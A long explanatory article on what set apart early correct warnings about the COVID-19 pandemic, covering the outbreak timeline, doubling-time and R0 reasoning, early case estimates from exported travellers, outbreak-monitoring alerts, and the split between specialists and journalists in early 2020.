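# What Distinguished Early Correct Warnings About the COVID Pandemic

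## The first weeks of the outbreak, and what counts as an early warning

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, China, first encountered it in December 2019, and it had reached nearly every country by the end of March 2020. In January and February, when almost all known cases were still in China, some scientists, officials, forecasters, investors and members of online groups said that the outbreak could become a pandemic, or worldwide epidemic. Many others read the same news and thought it would not, or said nothing. People have argued since about what distinguished the first group, and whether it was anything more than luck. The argument picked up again in 2026, when many people in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) compared the moment to February 2020. Making progress on the question requires knowing what was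 public on which day and having a rule for deciding whose statements count as warnings.

### From the first notices to the word "pandemic"

Most of the dates below appear in the World Health Organization's timeline of its own response (WHO, 2020) or in *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Several of the case counts come from *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which carried out an inquiry that WHO's member states had requested.

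- 30 December 2019: Wuhan's health commission sends the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. Internet users leak them within minutes.
- 31 December: the commission makes its first public statement and reports 27 cases.
- 13 January 2020: Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China, a traveller from Wuhan.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirm on national television that the virus passes from person to person.
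- 23 January: the authorities close off Wuhan, with 581 cases and 17 deaths reported. (Some later accounts misdate this.)
- 30 January: WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, the only level of formal alarm its rules then allowed. There are 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China.
- 21 February: an outbreak comes to light in northern Italy. The day before, Italy had three known cases, all in people who had caught the virus in China.
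- 11 March: WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic. The count is 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

The official numbers were most misleading in mid-January. *Small Data, Big Time* (2021), a retrospective by Qingyuan Zhao, a Cambridge statistician who grew up in Wuhan, gives the city's published totals as 59 cases on 5 January, 41 on 11 January, and still 41 on 16 January. Hospitals were filling up during this time, but the count did not rise because the local disease control office had no approved test kits before 16 January, and confirming a case took at least three to five days. On 14 January, WHO told a press briefing that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible" and also tweeted that the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of it. On 23 January, its emergency committee was still evenly split on whether to recommend declaring an emergency.

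Until 20 January, people who relied on official statements had some excuse for thinking that the disease came from a market and would stay there. From that date, anyone who followed the news could learn that it was spreading from person to person.

### Why a large outbreak looks small

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to stop the spread. An outbreak tends to continue if R0 is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn that R0 does not measure how severe a disease is or how fast it spreads, and that it depends on how people live and mix as well as on the germ. A high R0 also does not mean that a pandemic will follow. Zhao gives an estimate of 2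 to 4 for SARS, the related coronavirus disease of 2002–03, and governments contained SARS within months.

The speed of an outbreak also depends on the time between one infection and the next in a chain. Suppose each patient infects three others, so R0 is 3. If each step takes five days, a month holds six steps, and one case leads to 729 new infections at the sixth. If each step takes ten days, a month holds only three steps, and the figure is 27. Doubling time depends on both R0 and the interval between infections. With a fixed interval T, the number of new infections doubles every T × log 2 / log R0, or about three days in the faster case and six in the slower.

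One can also get it straight from two case counts without knowing anything about the biology. The formula, in the form that *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* uses for the early Wuhan data, is

doubling time = (days between the counts) × log 2 / log (later count ÷ earlier count).

WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 27 January lists 2,798 confirmed cases worldwide. Its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 19 March, 52 days later, lists 209,839. This 75-fold increase is a little over six doublings, or one every eight to nine days.

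Exponential growth looks small for a long time because each doubling adds about as many cases as all the earlier ones together. The first 100,000 confirmed cases took more than three months, and the next 100,000 took 12 days. WHO's count rose by 16,556 cases in the day to 19 March, nearly six times its total on 27 January. The danger was therefore easier to recognize early from the ratio of each count to the previous one than from the size of the latest count, which would have made it seem negligible until quite late.

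However, the eight-to-nine-day average describes the growth poorly. Cases rose far faster at first. WHO had counted 7,818 by 30 January, almost three times the total three days earlier, although some of that increase was testing catching up. The world total also combines two very different curves, which the table separates, with WHO's count for 20 February in the middle.

| | 27 January | 20 February | 19 March | Doubling time to 20 February | Doubling time after 20 February |
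|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,761 | 74,675 | 81,174 | 5 days | over 200 days |
| Outside China | 37 | 1,073 | 128,665 | 5 days | 4 days |
| World | 2,798 | 75,748 | 209,839 | 5 days | 19 days |

By late February the Chinese curve had nearly flattened, and because China had almost all the cases, the world total seemed to be flattening too. Outside China, the doubling never slowed. The count of 1,073 cases there needs some care, because 621 of those people had been aboard one quarantined cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*, and because health authorities elsewhere were mostly testing people with a link to China and so missed others. Despite these problems, the small counts from outside China mattered most.

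Extrapolating the case curve was not enough either. Anyone who projected China's cases to 19 March from the doubling time on 20 February would have predicted about 3.5 million, more than forty times the actual number. Growth stays exponential only while nearly everyone is still susceptible and behaviour stays the same, and the closures had changed behaviour. The hard judgement in February was whether other countries would manage similar closures and start them in time.

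Nobody knew the natural doubling time well either. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, put it at 2.3 to 3.3 days in Wuhan, where initial estimates had been six to seven. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* shows a similar split by type of publication, with 6.4 to 7.4 days in journal articles and 2.9 to 4.6 in preprints, which had not yet been reviewed. A careful reader who trusted only the journals would therefore have had the slower estimate. Over a month, doubling every seven days multiplies a count about twentyfold, while doubling every three days multiplies it about a thousandfold.

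### Which statements count

Later accounts tend to conflate four things that people said or did. One is predicting that a pandemic will come some day. Experts had done so for years. The Independent Panel counted 16 reports since 2011, from eleven high-level panels and commissions, that recommended ways to prepare, but few of the recommendations were carried out. The experts were right, but a general prediction doesn't show whether the person who made it could tell this outbreak from those that never became pandemics, so it does not count as an early warning.

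Early responses to the outbreak included noticing it, estimating the odds that it would spread, and urging action. Picking up the Wuhan notices in the first days and passing them on took attention and sometimes courage. Estimating the odds goes further, because later events can support or count against the estimate. Urging action depends on the drawbacks of the action as well as the odds. Someone who gives a pandemic a one in ten chance can sensibly tell a hospital to order masks, and someone who thinks it nearly certain can still advise against closing a border. All three responses can count as early warnings because they concern this particular outbreak, but passing on a notice counts only if it came with a judgement that the disease might spread or a call to prepare.

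An early correct warning is a dated statement, recorded before 20 February 2020, in which someone gave a substantial probability to a pandemic outside China or urged preparation for one. The date matters because the evidence changed so fast that the same claim was bolder on 19 January than on 21 January. The record must have been made at the time, as a post, email, article, trade or online forecast, so a later memory of having warned friends does not qualify.

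The warning must also be specific enough that it could have turned out wrong. A good model is *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a question that the forecasting website Good Judgment Open put to the public on 28 January. It specified a source (WHO), a date (20 March) and five ranges for the total, from under 10,000 cases to over 200,000, and 831 people recorded forecasts. The question fits the definition imperfectly, though, because the total could have passed 200,000 without the virus spreading much beyond China.

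Some cases are debatable. On 4 February WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged governments to act while they had a "window of opportunity", but also noted that there were only 176 cases outside China. He gave no odds, and a listener could have come away reassured. His statement was dated, public and a call to prepare, so it narrowly counts as an early warning. "Serious odds" is also imprecise. The term has no numerical threshold, and a person who gives a global pandemic a one-in-ten chance is giving a serious warning even if they think it unlikely.

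Even a clean list of such warnings would not show who had good judgement. Judging that requires the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind, such as outbreaks becoming severe pandemics, have happened in the past. The two earlier deadly coronavirus outbreaks gave reason for calm, since SARS infected 8,096 people before it ended and MERS, which appeared in 2012, never spread widely among people. Judging forecasters also requires knowing their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and a single pandemic provides very little evidence of that. The list could also be distorted by a selection effect, which arises when something other than chance determines which cases we see. One such effect is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the people who turned out right and forgetting similar people who turned out wrong. Hindsight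 bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Zhao, who spent early February trying to persuade others that the virus was spreading faster than the first papers reported, concedes that some hindsight bias is "perhaps unavoidable" in his own account.

### Why 20 February

In the week after the cut-off, share prices fell sharply, Italy locked down its first towns and, on 25 February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public to expect the virus to spread within the country. After that, it took much less independent judgement to say that a pandemic might be coming.

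On the day itself the evidence was mixed. China reported 399 new cases, bringing its total to nearly 75,000, and WHO rated the global risk "high", as it had on 27 January. But South Korea's count had doubled in a day to 104, and Iran had just reported its first two cases, both of them deaths. People could therefore see the virus taking hold outside China before the outbreak in Italy. Still, anyone who warned on 18 or 19 February did so while the headline number was improving, so a warning from those days is a fair test of whether someone was looking beyond that number.

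Any cutoff date for an early warning is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it changes who qualifies. A cutoff of 20 January excludes everyone who waited for official confirmation of human-to-human spread, and leaves mostly people who were close to the hospitals or who reasoned from the handful of cases abroad. So little evidence was public by then that people who were habitually alarmed would have qualified as easily as people with good judgement. A cutoff of 1 March includes people who were reacting to the Italian outbreak or to the markets. By 11 March almost anyone would qualify.

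People who came round between 20 and 25 February are hard to classify. A five-day delay mattered, because known cases outside China were doubling about every four days and so more than doubled in that time. But these people were still ahead of most governments and most of the public, and they don't count as early under this definition.

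## Clinicians, outbreak monitors and epidemic models

The first people to raise an alarm worked at Wuhan Central Hospital, and in late December they had laboratory results, which almost nobody else had. A company in Guangzhou received a patient's sample from the hospital on 24 December and had most of the genome of a SARS-like coronavirus three days later. Zhao, drawing on Chinese press reports, writes that a manager at the company called the hospital and disease control officials the same day.

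On 30 December Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department, saw a test report on another patient that named SARS coronavirus. She told a Chinese magazine the following March that she had circled the words in red and sent a photograph of the report to a doctor at another hospital. Doctors passed the photograph on until it reached Li Wenliang, an eye specialist at Ai's hospital. Li told a group chat of former medical school classmates that there were seven confirmed SARS cases from the Huanan seafood market, and attached the report. The message soon spread beyond the group.

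The police reprimanded Li for spreading misinformation. His warning was wrong in one detail, since the virus was a relative of SARS and not SARS itself. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after Li died of COVID-19 in early February.

The two doctors told colleagues that something like SARS was in the city's hospitals, so that they could be careful. Neither predicted an epidemic, let alone one outside China. Li's message probably just meets the definition of an early warning, but we can learn little from it about judgement from public evidence, because outsiders couldn't have seen the test report.

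### The alerts outside China

The monitoring services had much less information, mostly the two health commission notices that leaked on the evening of 30 December. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, heard about them that day by email. She is a deputy editor of ProMED, a volunteer-run service that emails outbreak reports to some 85,000 subscribers. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is time-stamped 23:59 on 30 December. It consists of two machine-translated Chinese news stories, with the official figure of 27 cases (seven of them severe), and a comment by Pollack. She wrote that the social media activity was "very reminiscent" of the rumours that came before SARS, and asked for information about the patients, their contacts and any test results. She gave no severity rating or forecast. She was too generous in thinking that the local government was being more transparent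 than in 2003.

HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, had sent its own alert at 11:12 p.m., a one-line email that mentioned seven people in critical condition, with a seriousness rating of 3 out of 5. According to AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans*, HealthMap's researchers took days to recognize the alert's importance. Such services send many alerts about outbreaks that never become serious, so a middling rating gave readers little reason to act.

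An article from the Pulitzer Center (2020) credited a computer with sounding the first international alarm. That is correct for the world outside China: by their time stamps, HealthMap's email preceded Pollack's post by 47 minutes. But Pollack had begun working on her post four hours before the email went out. When it did, it was already past noon on 31 December in Wuhan, where people had been sharing the leaked notices since the previous evening.

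BlueDot, a Toronto company that combines automated scanning with review by medical staff, alerted its clients at 10 a.m. on 31 December, ten hours after ProMED's post. According to Warner's article *Coronavirus* in The National, the alert described more than 20 cases of a severe respiratory syndrome, a link to the seafood market, and "no cause yet identified". BlueDot's staff thought it looked like the beginning of SARS. The company's founder, Kamran Khan, told Warner, "We didn't know it was going to turn into a global outbreak."

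Others made larger claims for BlueDot. Warner put the alert about a week ahead of WHO's public warnings. GDELT Project's *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts*, a blog post by BlueDot's data supplier, put it nearly a week ahead of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 6 January and well ahead of WHO on 9 January. The WHO date is wrong. CDC's *Outbreak of Pneumonia of Unknown Etiology (PUE) in Wuhan, China* cites an update and risk assessment that WHO posted on 5 January.

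Being five days ahead of WHO was also not much of an achievement, because the outbreak was already in the news. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019), a free bulletin from the University of Minnesota, covered the 27 cases on the same day as BlueDot's alert, citing statements from the governments of Hong Kong and Taiwan (Taiwan's officials also wrote to WHO that day). The three services' alerts amounted to roughly one piece of evidence, because BlueDot takes in ProMED's reports, HealthMap helps run ProMED's website, and all three relied on the same few Chinese notices and news stories.

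BlueDot's work on air travel was more informative than its alert. In early January, Khan and Isaac Bogoch, a physician in Toronto, ranked the 20 destinations that received the most passengers from Wuhan. The company named Bangkok, Seoul, Taipei and Tokyo as places the virus would probably reach, and Thailand reported the first case abroad on 13 January. BlueDot had predicted where the virus would go if it travelled, but not whether it would take hold there.

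Ranking risk by flights from China also stopped being useful once other countries began exporting the virus. *Passengers' destinations from China*, an article from February, reports that imported cases up to then fitted the flight-based models, and in its title describes the risk to Africa and South America as low. By the middle of the year, South America was among the worst-hit regions.

### Estimating the outbreak from three travellers

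In mid-January, Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 cases, partly because test kits were short and partly because local instructions allowed doctors to report only patients with a direct link to the seafood market. That rule excluded the cases that would have shown the virus spreading elsewhere in the city. Yet Zhao found in later interviews that by 10 January one hospital had filled all 16 of the intensive care beds it had set aside for pneumonia.

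Cases abroad offered a way round all this, because Thai and Japanese officials had found them. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, used two such cases on 16 January. The team, at Imperial College London, updated the estimate the next day, after Thailand found a second patient, and the result was *Report 1* (2020). The reasoning is that if one knows how likely an infected person in Wuhan is to turn up in another country, then the number who do turn up reveals roughly how many infected people there are. With the team's inputs it goes like this:

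1. About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. So on any one day a resident had a 1 in 5,756 chance of flying abroad.
2. An infected person could travel for about ten days before someone detected the illness: five or six days of incubation, then four or five between the first symptoms and hospital.
3. Ten days at 1 in 5,756 a day gives each case about a 1 in 576 chance of being found abroad.
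4. Three cases had turned up abroad, and 3 × 576 is about 1,730.

The team's statistical method gave 1,723, with a 95% confidence interval of 427 to 4,471. The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only three cases found abroad. One would expect to find 0.7 cases abroad if Wuhan had 427, and nearly eight if it had 4,471, so a count of three is not very surprising with either number. Each new patient also changes the estimate a lot. It had been 1,149 the day before, and one more sick traveller added 574.

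The estimate of 1,723 cases was therefore too uncertain to rely on, but the evidence that Wuhan had more than the 41 cases reported was much stronger. If Wuhan had had only 44 cases, counting the three travellers, the chance of three or more being detected abroad would have been less than 1 in 10,000 under the same assumptions. Imai and colleagues also tried other assumptions. For example, a smaller population around the airport gave 996 cases, and a shorter window for travel gave 2,155. The lowest bound of any of their intervals was 190. The undercount had been less clear a day earlier, because the official count was still just compatible with a single case abroad.

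The calculation treats travel as unrelated to infection, so its estimate would be too high if richer people were both more exposed and more likely to fly, or if someone had gone abroad to seek treatment. Other errors would make the estimate too low. The team ignored residents who fell ill only after returning home, and it counted only cases severe enough for hospital. For the official count to be right, the errors that raised the estimate would have had to be very large.

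The gap was alarming because it suggested that the virus was spreading between people. The first two patients abroad had not visited the seafood market, and a single market could hardly have infected well over a thousand people directly. Imai and colleagues wrote cautiously that self-sustaining spread between people "should not be ruled out". They asked for wider testing of pneumonia patients in Wuhan and well-connected Chinese cities, and they did not discuss a pandemic. But their estimate came three days before Chinese officials confirmed human-to-human transmission, and anyone with the flight numbers could have checked the arithmetic. It may be the best example from this period of public, easily verified evidence that was strongly at odds with the official account.

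### The estimates that followed

Five days later, the same approach gave about 4,000 cases in *Report 2* (2020). The Imperial team warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because reporting delays and the small number of exported cases made the growth rate impossible to estimate. The team then estimated that a reproduction number of 2.6 could have produced an outbreak of that size by 18 January.

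Two other teams built fuller models. In *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV*, published in The Lancet, Wu, Leung and Leung (2020) of the University of Hong Kong divided Wuhan's population into people who were susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or no longer infectious. They calculated how many people would move between these groups each day, then looked for the R0 that best reproduced the dates when exported cases fell ill. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2020), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV*, fitted a similar model to case counts from Chinese cities and from abroad.

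| Date | Estimate by | R0 (95% range) | Size of the Wuhan outbreak (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Imai and colleagues | none | 1,723 cases by 12 January (427–4,471) |
| 22 January | *Report 2* | none | 4,000 cases by 18 January (1,000–9,700) |
| 25 January | Imperial team | 2.6 (1.5–3.5) | none |
| 28 January | Read and colleagues | 3.11 (2.39–4.13) | 21,022 infections by 22 January (11,090–33,490) |
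| 31 January | Wu and colleagues | 2.68 (2.47–2.86) | 75,815 infections by 25 January (37,304–130,330) |
| 9 February | Zhao and co-authors | 5.7 (3.4–9.2) | none |

The Imperial estimates cover only fairly serious illness, while the later ones cover all infections, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Still, Wu and colleagues' central estimate was more than 130 times the 572 confirmed cases Wuhan had announced by 25 January.

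A health ministry can also use R0 to estimate how much transmission it must prevent to stop an epidemic. The required share is 1 − 1/R0, which is 62% for an R0 of 2.6 and 82% for an R0 of 5.7.

The most dramatic forecast came from the first version of Read and colleagues' paper, dated 23 January. It estimated R0 at 3.8 and predicted 191,529 infections in Wuhan by 4 February, with a range of 132,751 to 273,649. The forecast assumed no controls and no change in travel. The authorities closed Wuhan, also on 23 January, so those assumptions no longer held and the forecast cannot be judged fairly against the actual number of infections.

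One can still judge how sure the team was of its inputs. The first version gave R0 a range of only 3.6 to 4.0. Five days later, after adding a day's data and improving the statistics, the team lowered its estimate of R0 to 3.11, well below that range, and made the new range about four times as wide. The modelled epidemic did not slow, because the team had also cut its estimate of how long people stay infectious from 3.6 days to 1.6. The new version put the number of people infected in Wuhan on 29 January at 105,077. Read and colleagues wrote that this would be a "gross overestimate" if transmission had fallen.

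Zhao makes a similar criticism of Wu and colleagues, and it is more serious because their paper was influential. The paper describes 78 exported cases but estimates R0 only from people who had fallen ill by 19 January, and Zhao counts 17 of those. He fitted a simple growth curve to those 17 and got nearly the same R0, 2.6, but his range was 1.4 to 5.0, much wider than their 2.47 to 2.86. When he added the people who fell ill from 20 to 23 January, his estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.9 days to 3.9.

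Exported cases also underrepresented recent infections, because someone infected in Wuhan on 22 January had only a day to fly out before the city closed, while someone infected on 15 January had a week. This bias made the growth look slower than it was. After correcting for it, Zhao and his co-authors got a doubling time of 2.9 days, less than half of Wu and colleagues' 6.4. They posted the result on 9 February but never found a journal that would publish it.

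The models' estimates of how fast the virus spread differed by a factor of two. But the bottom of every range for R0, including those that Zhao recalculated, was above 1, so all of them implied that the virus would keep spreading if left alone.

### Whether people spread the virus before they felt ill

The best argument for calm was that governments had stopped SARS, which had a similar R0. Whether they could also stop COVID depended largely on how much it spread before people felt ill, which is called presymptomatic transmission.

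Health workers contain a disease like SARS by finding sick people quickly, isolating them and following up their contacts. Suppose they do this so well that patients infect others only before their first symptom. With an R0 of 2.6, the epidemic then shrinks if less than about 38% of transmission happens before symptoms. If the share is half, each patient still infects 1.3 others on average, and the epidemic grows. Isolation is slower in practice, so the true threshold is lower.

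SARS had been unusually easy to control. Wu and colleagues noted that it caused virtually no infections without symptoms and that around 100% of its cases were hospitalised. By late January the new virus looked different. Doctors had described a family in Shenzhen in which an infected member had no symptoms, and on 26 January China's health minister, Ma Xiaowei, told reporters that people could pass the virus on during the incubation period. On 30 January, German doctors reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that an apparently healthy visitor from Shanghai had infected a colleague near Munich. Within days it emerged that the visitor had had mild symptoms, which weakened the best-documented case of spread without symptoms just as people were beginning to cite it.

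The evidence in February was therefore only suggestive. *The Novel Coronavirus*, a later review, cites an estimate that 64% of infected travellers had no symptoms yet when they landed, so airport temperature checks could not catch them. But being infected without symptoms is different from infecting others without symptoms. People with SARS also had an incubation period of about five days and could board a plane feeling fine. SARS had been containable because they seldom infected others until they were ill, and most were then ill enough to notice. The crucial question was whether this was also true of the new virus.

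Wu and colleagues wrote on 31 January, before presymptomatic transmission was certain, that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world "could become inevitable", because so many infected people were leaving China before they had symptoms and there were no large-scale measures to stop the spread. Even without that certainty, SARS had become a much less reassuring precedent. People who were mildly ill and still going out would have caused much the same trouble, and the models already implied that most infections in Wuhan were going uncounted.

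### Severity, timing and what governments would do

The modellers could say little about how deadly the disease was, partly because the finding that made the outbreak look large also made it look mild. On 23 January the worldwide count was 581 cases, nearly all of them in China, and 17 deaths, a fatality rate of 2.9%. Dividing the same 17 deaths by Read and colleagues' estimate of 21,022 infections gives 0.08%, less than many people would expect from influenza. That figure was too low, because many infections were too recent to have ended in death, but nobody could say by how much. Read and colleagues wrote that there was no accurate estimate of the fatality rate yet. A reader who fully accepted their findings about the spread could therefore still expect something like a bad flu season.

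The comparison with SARS misled people here too. *The coronavirus outbreak*, an article for family doctors from 29 January, reassured readers that the new virus seemed less deadly than SARS and said it would be "incredibly difficult" to contain across borders. Both statements were correct, but the lower fatality rate did not justify reassurance. SARS killed about one in ten patients and fewer than 800 people in all. A virus with a tenth of that fatality rate would kill as many people if it infected ten times as many, or about 80,000, and this one was plainly capable of infecting far more.

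Forecasts of the epidemic's growth within China proved too low in late January and too high over the following weeks. Read and his co-authors reviewed their forecasts for the last week of January in the 2021 version of their paper, *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*. Their predictions of cases abroad had been reasonable, but cases in Hubei and other Chinese cities had grown faster than the model predicted, perhaps because testing had improved. Wu and colleagues thought it likely that epidemics in several other big Chinese cities were already growing exponentially, one or two weeks behind Wuhan's, but none of those cities had an epidemic like Wuhan's.

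This was because China's controls turned out to be stronger than any in the models. Wu and colleagues simulated what would happen if people's precautions did not change transmission, cut it by a quarter or cut it by half, taking the upper limit from research on influenza. With an R0 of 2.68, even halving transmission leaves a reproduction number of 1.34, so the epidemic grows in all three scenarios. The modellers were more accurate about the effect of closing Wuhan's transport links. Chinazzi et al., in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, later estimated that the travel quarantine by itself delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only three to five days. Restrictions on daily life inside cities accounted for most of the reduction in spread, and no model in January could have predicted whether Italy or the United States would be willing to copy them.

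The modellers showed, three to four weeks before the outbreak in Italy, that the virus would spread widely unless governments prevented well over half of all transmission. It is a bit too generous to say that they predicted the pandemic. A call to prepare did not require a view about what governments would do, but a forecast of a pandemic did, and epidemiologists could not estimate that from flight data.

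Wu and colleagues issued such a call on 31 January, nearly three weeks before the cut-off, making their paper the clearest early correct warning from this group. *Nowcasting and forecasting potential domestic and international spread of COVID-2019* (2020), the team's summary for the university's website, describes the virus's pandemic potential as still unclear but advises authorities worldwide to secure test reagents, drugs, protective equipment, hospital supplies and, above all, staff.

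## What specialists and journalists said in public

Infectious disease specialists disagreed publicly throughout January and February, sometimes within a single article. Most people learned about the outbreak from the news and never saw a modelling paper, so what they heard depended a good deal on which specialist a reporter had called. Their statements from those months give some support both to later accounts that "the experts" missed the pandemic and to accounts that the experts saw it coming.

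### The specialists who expected a pandemic

Late in January, Scientific American's *Experts Warn of Possible Sustained Global Spread of New Coronavirus* reported that some specialists thought containment might no longer be feasible. Trevor Bedford, who tracks viruses through their genes at a cancer research centre in Seattle, was already alarmed. In *‘Then the world caved in’* (Skerrett, 2021), the health reporter Helen Branswell describes interviewing him by phone on 24 January. Bedford thought there were 13 known cases outside China, and Branswell told him there were 29. He was using a rule of thumb, apparently much like the Imperial team's, in which each case found abroad stood for about 500 others, so the correction raised his estimate from 6,500 to 14,500 during the call. "If it's not contained shortly, I think we are looking at a pandemic," he told her. Branswell's account dates from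 a year later, so it is weaker evidence than an article from that week would be.

The best-known article of this kind appeared in the New York Times on 2 February. McNeil (2020), in *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say*, reported that many of the world's leading specialists now thought a pandemic was likely. Anthony Fauci, the US government's most senior infectious disease scientist, said it was "almost certainly" coming. Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, thought it "increasingly unlikely that the virus can be contained". Peter Piot, head of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, was "increasingly alarmed" and pointed out that even 1% mortality would mean 10,000 deaths per million people.

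All three statements qualify as early correct warnings, since they came 18 days before the cutoff. But they claimed less than they seem to in retrospect, and someone who believed them completely could still have expected a repeat of the 2009 swine flu. McNeil defined a pandemic as an ongoing epidemic on two or more continents. The swine flu had met that standard and killed about 285,000 people, fewer than seasonal flu normally does. Fauci had 2009 in mind, and he answered his own question about whether this pandemic would be catastrophic with "I don't know." Frieden also said that nobody knew how far the virus would spread or how deadly it would be.

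McNeil also quoted people who were less worried. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies at WHO, saw evidence that the virus could still be contained. Ian Lipkin, a Columbia University virologist who was advising the Chinese authorities, thought the deserted streets and cancelled events might have slowed the epidemic in China, and he was right. William Schaffner of Vanderbilt University thought the virus unlikely to spread widely in countries with alert health systems. He said American doctors would ask every patient with a fever about travel to China or contact with a traveller, and would isolate anyone who said yes.

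Schaffner made the most specific case for calm. His argument fails because the screening question misses anyone who caught the virus in a third country or from someone who did not know they were infected.

This disagreement was public. On 3 February, KFF Health News' *As Coronavirus Cases Rise In China* (2020), a daily digest of health reporting, put Fauci's "almost certainly" beside Ryan's view that it was not too late. A day later the Washington Post published *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus* (Konyndyk, 2020), in which a former head of US foreign disaster relief called for action without waiting for the argument to be settled. He acknowledged that no other country had yet experienced conditions like Wuhan's.

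### The comparison with influenza

Specialists who reassured the public usually did so by comparing the virus with flu. KFF Health News collected several examples in its late-2020 investigation, *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*. On 24 January Schaffner told the news service that the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon" next to influenza, which can kill up to 61,000 Americans a year, and that "the risk is trivial." On 18 February JAMA, a leading medical journal, released a podcast titled "The 2020 Influenza Epidemic — More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". On 2 March Paul Offit, who had led development of a rotavirus vaccine, said on television that he couldn't imagine the virus doing "even one-tenth of the damage" that influenza does in the United States each year.

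The podcast's title was true on the day. Influenza had been killing Americans all winter, and the United States had no known deaths from the coronavirus. But the title compared a fairly predictable seasonal total with a number that could double every few days. A death toll that starts at one and doubles every four days passes 61,000 in 64 days. Nobody could be sure that this would happen in the United States, but the current toll was no evidence that it wouldn't. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had made a related point in an Associated Press report of 2 February, carried by PBS as *New China virus details show challenge for outbreak control*. He noted that flu kills only about 0.1% of the people it infects but still kills hundreds of thousands because it infects so many.

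Offit's remark is harder to excuse than the January ones because it came a week after the first Italian lockdowns and the CDC's warning to the public. One-tenth of a bad flu year is about 6,000 deaths, and the United States recorded more than eighty times as many within a year.

Some flu comparisons also used bad numbers. PJ Media's *The Great Pestilence Panic of 2020* (2020), a column from 27 January, put the R0 of influenza at 2 to 5, which made the new virus's 2.6 look ordinary. Most estimates for seasonal flu are below 2.

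Journalists were as divided as their sources, often within one newsroom. On 31 January, a tweet from the American news site Vox included the words "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." WHO had declared an emergency the day before, and Wu and colleagues warned of outbreaks in major cities worldwide the same day, so a flat "no" had little support even then. According to the Washington Examiner, Vox deleted the tweet on 24 March, saying it "no longer reflects the current reality". More than 600 Americans had died by then, TheWrap reported in *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well*.

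Six days after the tweet, the Vox writer Kelsey Piper published an article arguing nearly the opposite. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes it at length in his Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. Piper granted that flu had killed more people in January but said the coronavirus might kill more in February. The official count of 24,324 cases was probably too low, she wrote, because Wuhan's hospitals could test only the most severe patients. Nobody knew whether China would regain control, or whether countries with weak health systems would spot their first cases in time. If both went badly, deaths could reach the tens of thousands. She concluded that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic, but that scenario is still in play", and in a second article she urged readers to stock up on food and supplies.

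Piper's article was a worse forecast than Fauci's remark four days earlier, because she thought a bad outcome unlikely and her figure for one was far too low. It still counts as an early correct warning, since she treated the danger as serious and told people to prepare. Alexander, who disclosed that he knew Piper personally, thought the advice mattered more than the forecast. Others took similar positions. Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), from 23 January, argued that concern was appropriate because so little was known. Bloomberg Opinion's *Coronavirus fears fade but scientists still worry* called a nightmare scenario "extremely unlikely" but said news coverage had become too reassuring.

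Worry about causing panic persisted up to the cut-off. On 19 February, the journalism scholar Wahl-Jorgensen (2020) argued in *Feeling panicked about coronavirus?* that coverage of new epidemics often stokes unnecessary fear. Alexander's post lists dismissive headlines from the Washington Post, the Daily Beast and the New York Times, including "The pandemic panic". But he took the list from a website that had compiled the worst examples, and the New York Times also published McNeil's article. So the headlines show that dismissive coverage was easy to find, but not how common it was.

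Alexander accepts the journalists' excuse that they were relaying expert opinion, but says they should have asked the experts how confident they were. Hardly any of the statements above came with a probability, though a few specialists did give probabilities in surveys. "Unlikely" could mean 40% or 1%, and a reader would want to prepare very differently for each.

### Why many specialists held back

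The specialists KFF Health News interviewed at the end of 2020 gave several explanations, including experience with earlier outbreaks. The United States had come through SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika, bird flu and a mild swine flu pandemic in under twenty years, and Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University expert on health law, said there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". Caitlin Rivers, a Johns Hopkins epidemiologist who had tweeted her worries from the beginning, said officials have to weigh such fears against the fact that most small outbreaks abroad never become global threats.

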